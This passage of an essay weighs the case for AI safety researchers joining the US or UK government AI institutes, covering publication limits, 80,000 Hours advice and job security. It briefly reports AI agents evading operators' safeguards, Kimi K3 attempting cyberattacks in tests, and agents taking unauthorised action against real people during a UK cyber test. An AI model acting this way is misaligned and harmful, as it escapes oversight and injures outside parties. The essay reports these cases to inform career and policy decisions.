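The centre's work still covers loss of control. In October 2026 it published guidance for companies whose AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, break out of the limits set for them. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's safeguards. It advises companies to monitor for such behaviour, keep the evidence, shut the activity down and check their containment before restarting, and also to notify the government. The guidance is voluntary, but a researcher worried about loss of control would recognise it as relevant.

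The larger threat to the centre's mandate is that other parts of the government will take over the important decisions. In June 2026 Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered" frontier models. The order let the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, according to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Senator Ted Budd's office.

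In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and a wish to have the centre's leaders closer to the people making AI policy.

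Critics of the centre's informal reporting line to the White House fear that officials there could alter or bury findings that embarrass the tech industry. Others think that being closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

The optimists have a point about influence, since people in power can ignore even excellent tests from a small office within a standards agency, and the centre already has a role in the administration's plan for testing models before deployment. But the same arrangement would make it easier to overrule the staff. Cairncross's office was behind the request in September that kept new American models from the UK institute. More funding for the centre is still only a hope, although OpenAI has also asked policymakers for it.

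Congress could make the centre harder to abolish by writing it into law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has called for it to become a permanent unit of NIST, MeriTalk reported. Making it permanent would not by itself stop the White House from choosing its director or setting its priorities.

### Losing the freedom to publish

In June 2026 the administration stopped the US centre from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A month earlier the Commerce Department had removed details of the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explaining why.

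Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 30 June. He wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios, which suggests that he already thought the White House made such decisions. His argument was about competition as much as safety. He said that published tests help American companies improve their models and warn businesses about security flaws in Chinese ones. Budd accepted that the NSA had to protect sensitive information but wanted the centre to publish its research "to the extent possible".

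The halt was only partial. On 17 July NIST (2026) released the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The centre found that the model might resist hijacking and attempts to get round its safeguards better than other Chinese models that anyone can download. That month the centre and the UK institute also published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. NIST reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks during the tests. The centre later published an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

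The centre has also continued to issue guidance. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain from using AI. The public can comment on the draft until February 2027.

So the centre still publishes some research, despite reports that it has stopped, but the kind of results it makes public has changed. Every model named in NIST's list of the centre's news since June is Chinese. Researchers there can still publish methods and criticism of a foreign competitor's model. They have much less reason to expect that the public will see their findings about the next model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and those findings could matter far more.

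The UK institute is in a better position. It advertises opportunities for staff to publish, and it has published results on Mythos, an American model. It has also been willing to publicise its own mistakes, disclosing in 2026 that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

Staff still can't publish everything, because some results would help attackers and some rely on a lab's confidential information. Lab researchers face similar limits, and their employer has a commercial interest in what gets published. A candidate for any of these jobs should ask who can block a paper, and whether that person has ever approved one with unfavorable findings about an important model.

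## The arguments for and against taking the job

An insecure job can still be worth taking if a researcher would do enough good in it. Most published advice on this comes from 80,000 Hours and posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion sites that many people in AI safety read. Much of it is about lab jobs, so readers have to work out how it applies to the institutes.

### What 80,000 Hours advises

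80,000 Hours had long recommended technical safety research so strongly that some readers with technical skills took it to be their main option. In March 2024 it tried to correct that impression with *The case for taking your technical expertise to the field of AI policy*, which argued that such people may underrate what they could contribute to policy, and mentioned both institutes. Experts in Washington had told 80,000 Hours that even fairly modest credentials, such as a bachelor's degree in computer science, can be highly sought after in policy jobs.

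80,000 Hours is more guarded about labs. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) answers "it's complicated". Arden Koehler (2024) posted a rewritten version on the EA Forum and explained that events since the original had made the organisation more concerned about working at these companies. It still thinks some lab safety jobs are among the most valuable anywhere, because staff get better models, more computing power and strong colleagues. But it thinks most other lab jobs mainly speed up the development of dangerous systems. It puts the two institutes at the top of its list of alternatives, and notes that they struggle to recruit because they pay less.

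80,000 Hours gives more warnings with its advice on American government jobs. In *AI policy in the US government*, it recommends these jobs to people who suit them, but says they carry a higher risk of accidental harm than most AI governance work. It generally advises against starting in a junior civil service post, because promotion to an influential one takes so long. A senior lab researcher therefore has a better case for joining the US centre than a new graduate.

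Even a senior researcher may never find out whether their work helped. 80,000 Hours recommends the US centre as an employer in *AI policy and strategy research*, but several experts warned the organisation that much AI governance research may prove useless. When a government adopts a policy, it is usually hard to tell whether a particular piece of research made the difference.

### Joseph Bloom's case for the UK institute

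Joseph Bloom runs the UK institute's work on model transparency. When he advertised jobs on his team on LessWrong in 2026, he said they were likely to be very high impact. A reader asked him to justify this, and he replied that if politicians become willing to act on AI, they will need people who know which rules would work. If politicians remain unwilling, he argued, the institute can still make it easier for labs to behave well, and can put pressure on them by showing that their defences fail or their safety arguments are flawed.

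He also defended the institute's honesty. His team records its predictions in advance and asks people inside and outside to attack its results. Staff can't have significant conflicts of interest, and most of the senior ones could work at a lab if they wanted to, so they have little reason to please a lab. He conceded that junior staff might hope for a lab job later.

The argument about two futures is useful because only half of it depends on ministers. It would be stronger with an example of a lab that changed course because of his team. But his team has one clear technical advantage. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert offers access to written reasoning from several labs' models, so staff can compare how easy the models are to monitor. A researcher at one lab would not normally see its competitors' raw reasoning.

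Bloom offered to make the best case for any opposing view readers suggested. One reader responded that the institute was among the best places to help advanced AI go well, and encouraged people to apply, but gave no reasons.

### Irving's reasons for moving

Irving's 2024 essay began with the slow pace of safety research. Every technical approach still had important milestones to reach before anyone could rely on it, and researchers had known about many of the problems for years. Irving wrote that most people at labs meant well, but that market forces constantly pushed them to put speed before caution. He wanted to make sure governments understood the risks, and he thought they could help companies coordinate on safer choices.

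But slow progress is also a reason to do more safety research. Christiano returned to a nonprofit because of a similar worry. Irving's reason favours working in government only if officials can gain time that researchers can't. He had become more hopeful about this by the time he left. In *Reflections on AISI* he wrote that the range of useful actions open to governments had seemed to shrink after 2024 but had recently expanded enormously. Still, the institute's stark letter to the prime minister in November had not led to any binding limit on the labs by early December.

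Irving also thought that technical work close to policy had a greater shortage of people, especially senior people, than the rest of AI safety. He discussed the move with many others, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice. That judgement was about 2024, and the institute has since grown from dozens of staff to hundreds, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*.

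The shortage is now probably worst among senior staff. Irving and Leung have left their full-time posts, and at least two members of the institute's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, helped to found Resolution, which said more of their colleagues would join. The alignment team had run a £30 million research programme. An experienced research director would probably make more difference at the institute now than another junior researcher.

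His third concern was that safety work at labs also speeds up AI. Irving believed the benefits often outweighed this, but the arguments made him uneasy, and he was relieved to be doing work he was confident was good overall. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made models easier to control but also more useful, and arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance. Institute staff can also speed up AI, since a lab can use their findings to build a better product, but they add much less to a model's abilities than the people who train it.

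These arguments support additional researchers moving to government institutes, but Irving never argued that everyone should. He wrote in 2024 that it would be bad if all technical safety researchers worked close to policy. In his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that many safety researchers at labs are wrong to stay. Labs already have many safety researchers, so each extra one adds less, and colleagues would take over some of the work of anyone who left. He said the result would probably be bad if they all left at once.

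This argument is convincing for someone who works on a popular problem alongside several capable colleagues, but much less so for the only person at a lab who understands a particular danger. Irving thinks researchers too often see themselves as that person, and should instead think of themselves as people with broad knowledge that a government could use. But he gave no estimate of how quickly the value of an extra researcher falls as a lab or an institute grows, so we can't use his argument to work out how many should move.

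### Who is making the case

Most of the public testimony in favour of the institutes comes from people who joined them or recruit for them. Irving ended his essay by inviting readers to apply, and Bloom was hiring for his team. UK AISI quotes Irving and the Oxford professor Yarin Gal on its recruitment page, and lists both as former staff. Tom Reed, who interviewed Irving, used to work with him at the institute.

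80,000 Hours also has a stake in the answer. It advertises the institute's vacancies and uses Leung's move as an example in *What should you do next?*, a page for people at frontier labs. It also discloses a tie on the other side, since a cofounder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president.

The testimony may still be true, and insiders know things that outsiders don't. But people who turned the institute down, or left unhappy, have written very little. The debate about institute jobs is also much less developed than the one about lab jobs. 80,000 Hours drew on three surveys of experts for its advice on lab jobs, whereas an early EA Forum post, *Jobs at the AI Safety Institute*, simply welcomed the news that a safety organisation was hiring for more than 20 roles.

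### Replaceability

An institute might easily find someone just as good, in which case a new recruit would have little counterfactual impact. The same is true of labs. In *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab*, Bilal Chughtai (2025) set out the arguments he had considered before accepting a job on a lab safety team. He wrote that many more people want such jobs than labs can hire, and that the next-best candidate may or may not be much worse.

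80,000 Hours gives little weight to replaceability, the idea that someone else would do the job if you didn't. An employer's offer is some evidence that you would do the work better than the runner-up, and hiring another good person usually means more work gets done. 80,000 Hours was responding to people who cite replaceability to excuse harmful lab work, but the same reasoning supports taking a useful government job.

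The institutes probably find it harder than labs to replace a strong candidate, because lower pay and nationality and residence requirements rule out many other candidates. Candidates can test this by asking the hiring manager how long the post would stay empty if they turned it down.

### Labs decide what to build

Chughtai's best argument for labs is that safety research matters only if it affects an important AI system. Outsiders need the people who build the system to read their work, believe it and use it. At a lab, a manager is responsible for making that happen. If very powerful AI is only a few years away, outsiders' ideas also have less time to spread.

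But Chughtai noted that most promising approaches to AI safety began outside AI labs, which took them up once they had shown promise. His example was AI control, which aims to keep people safe from a model even if it is working against them. The nonprofit Redwood Research pioneered it, and OpenAI and Anthropic now use it for some of their monitoring.

Chughtai also warned that changing a lab's priorities from within is probably far harder than people expect. Several senior safety staff left OpenAI in spring 2024 after losing confidence in its leaders.

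Government staff can also reach people lab staff can't. Irving told 80,000 Hours that governments sometimes listen only to other governments. Foreign governments were more receptive to research by METR or Apollo when the institute presented it alongside its own. The institute also had its own test results to show them. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), it was the only government body outside the United States that could test Mythos, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

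### Speaking freely

Civil servants can't easily campaign against their own government's AI policy. This could soon matter more for Americans, because the administration reportedly plans to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* warns that White House staff must advance the administration's policies whatever they personally think.

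Lab staff can't always speak freely either. Until May 2024 OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. Chughtai added that lab researchers may keep quiet about causes their colleagues or managers dislike, even when no rule stops them from speaking.

One reason Resolution gave for staying outside the labs was "We might need to yell". If its researchers find only obstacles to alignment, they want to be able to say so loudly. Neither Chughtai nor 80,000 Hours compares what lab staff and institute staff can say in public, which is a serious gap in the advice. A researcher who expects to campaign should probably choose a nonprofit over a lab or an institute. One who would rather brief ministers in private has a good reason to choose the UK institute.

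### Lending credibility to labs

Government tests could make a lab look safer than it is. 80,000 Hours lists this among the ways officials can do accidental harm, by implying that someone is managing the risks when nobody is. In 2024, a commenter on Remmelt Ellen's LessWrong post *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* raised a similar worry about labs, asking whether 80,000 Hours gave them a "Halo Effect" by recommending jobs there.

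The institutes face a real danger because labs can mention government tests when they launch a model, and a customer could easily mistake such a test for official approval. Bloom wrote that his team had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, and referred readers to the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies it.

Bloom would answer that testers who expose weak defences make it harder for a lab to claim that its model is safe. That works only if the testers can publish bad results, which is much less certain at the US centre than in Britain.

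Close personal ties between government and labs could also weaken public trust. Matt Clifford, who helped build the Frontier AI Taskforce, took a job at Anthropic in 2026. That September he resigned as chair of ARIA, a public research agency, after the MP Chi Onwurah raised a conflict of interest concern, Times Higher Education reported. Nobody has alleged he did anything improper, but his move shows that even very senior people sometimes go from government to a lab, which makes Bloom's point about incentives less reassuring.

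### How much more an insecure job must achieve

Job security affects how long a researcher can expect to stay in a government post. Suppose a researcher plans to stay for five years and is certain to keep the job for the first. If the chance of keeping it through each later year is *p*, the expected time in the post is 1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + *p*⁴ years.

| Chance of keeping the post each later year | Chance of still having it in year 3 | Chance of still having it in year 5 | Expected years | Good needed per year, compared with a secure post |
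|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.0 | 1.0 times |
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 4.1 | 1.2 times |
| 60% | 36% | 13% | 2.3 | 2.2 times |

To match a fully secure post, the researcher has to do only about a fifth more good each year at 90%, but more than twice as much at 60%. These percentages are not estimates for either institute.

The example understates the case for government work in one way, because lab jobs are insecure too. If the researcher's alternative is a lab job with a 90% chance of surviving each year, they would need to do about 1.8 times as much good a year in the government job with a 60% chance, not 2.2 times.

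The calculation also gives every year equal weight. Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. If only the first two years matter, the 60% post yields 1.6 expected years and needs to do only 1.25 times as much good per year to match a secure one. Someone who expects slower progress should worry more about whether the job will last.

The largest omission is career capital, which researchers keep when a post ends. 80,000 Hours rates labs among the best places to gain it, but warns that high pay can make people stay too long and that a financial stake in a lab can put off later employers, including governments. Government experience can also lead to good jobs. Brigit Goebelbecker, for example, spent two years on strategy at the UK institute before the Cooperative AI Foundation chose her as its first chief executive.

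A researcher's contacts and knowledge of government may become more valuable after they leave. 80,000 Hours points out that long-time biosecurity specialists became trusted advisers very quickly because of Covid-19. A researcher who loses a post at the US centre after two years could become one too if an AI crisis makes officials look for help.
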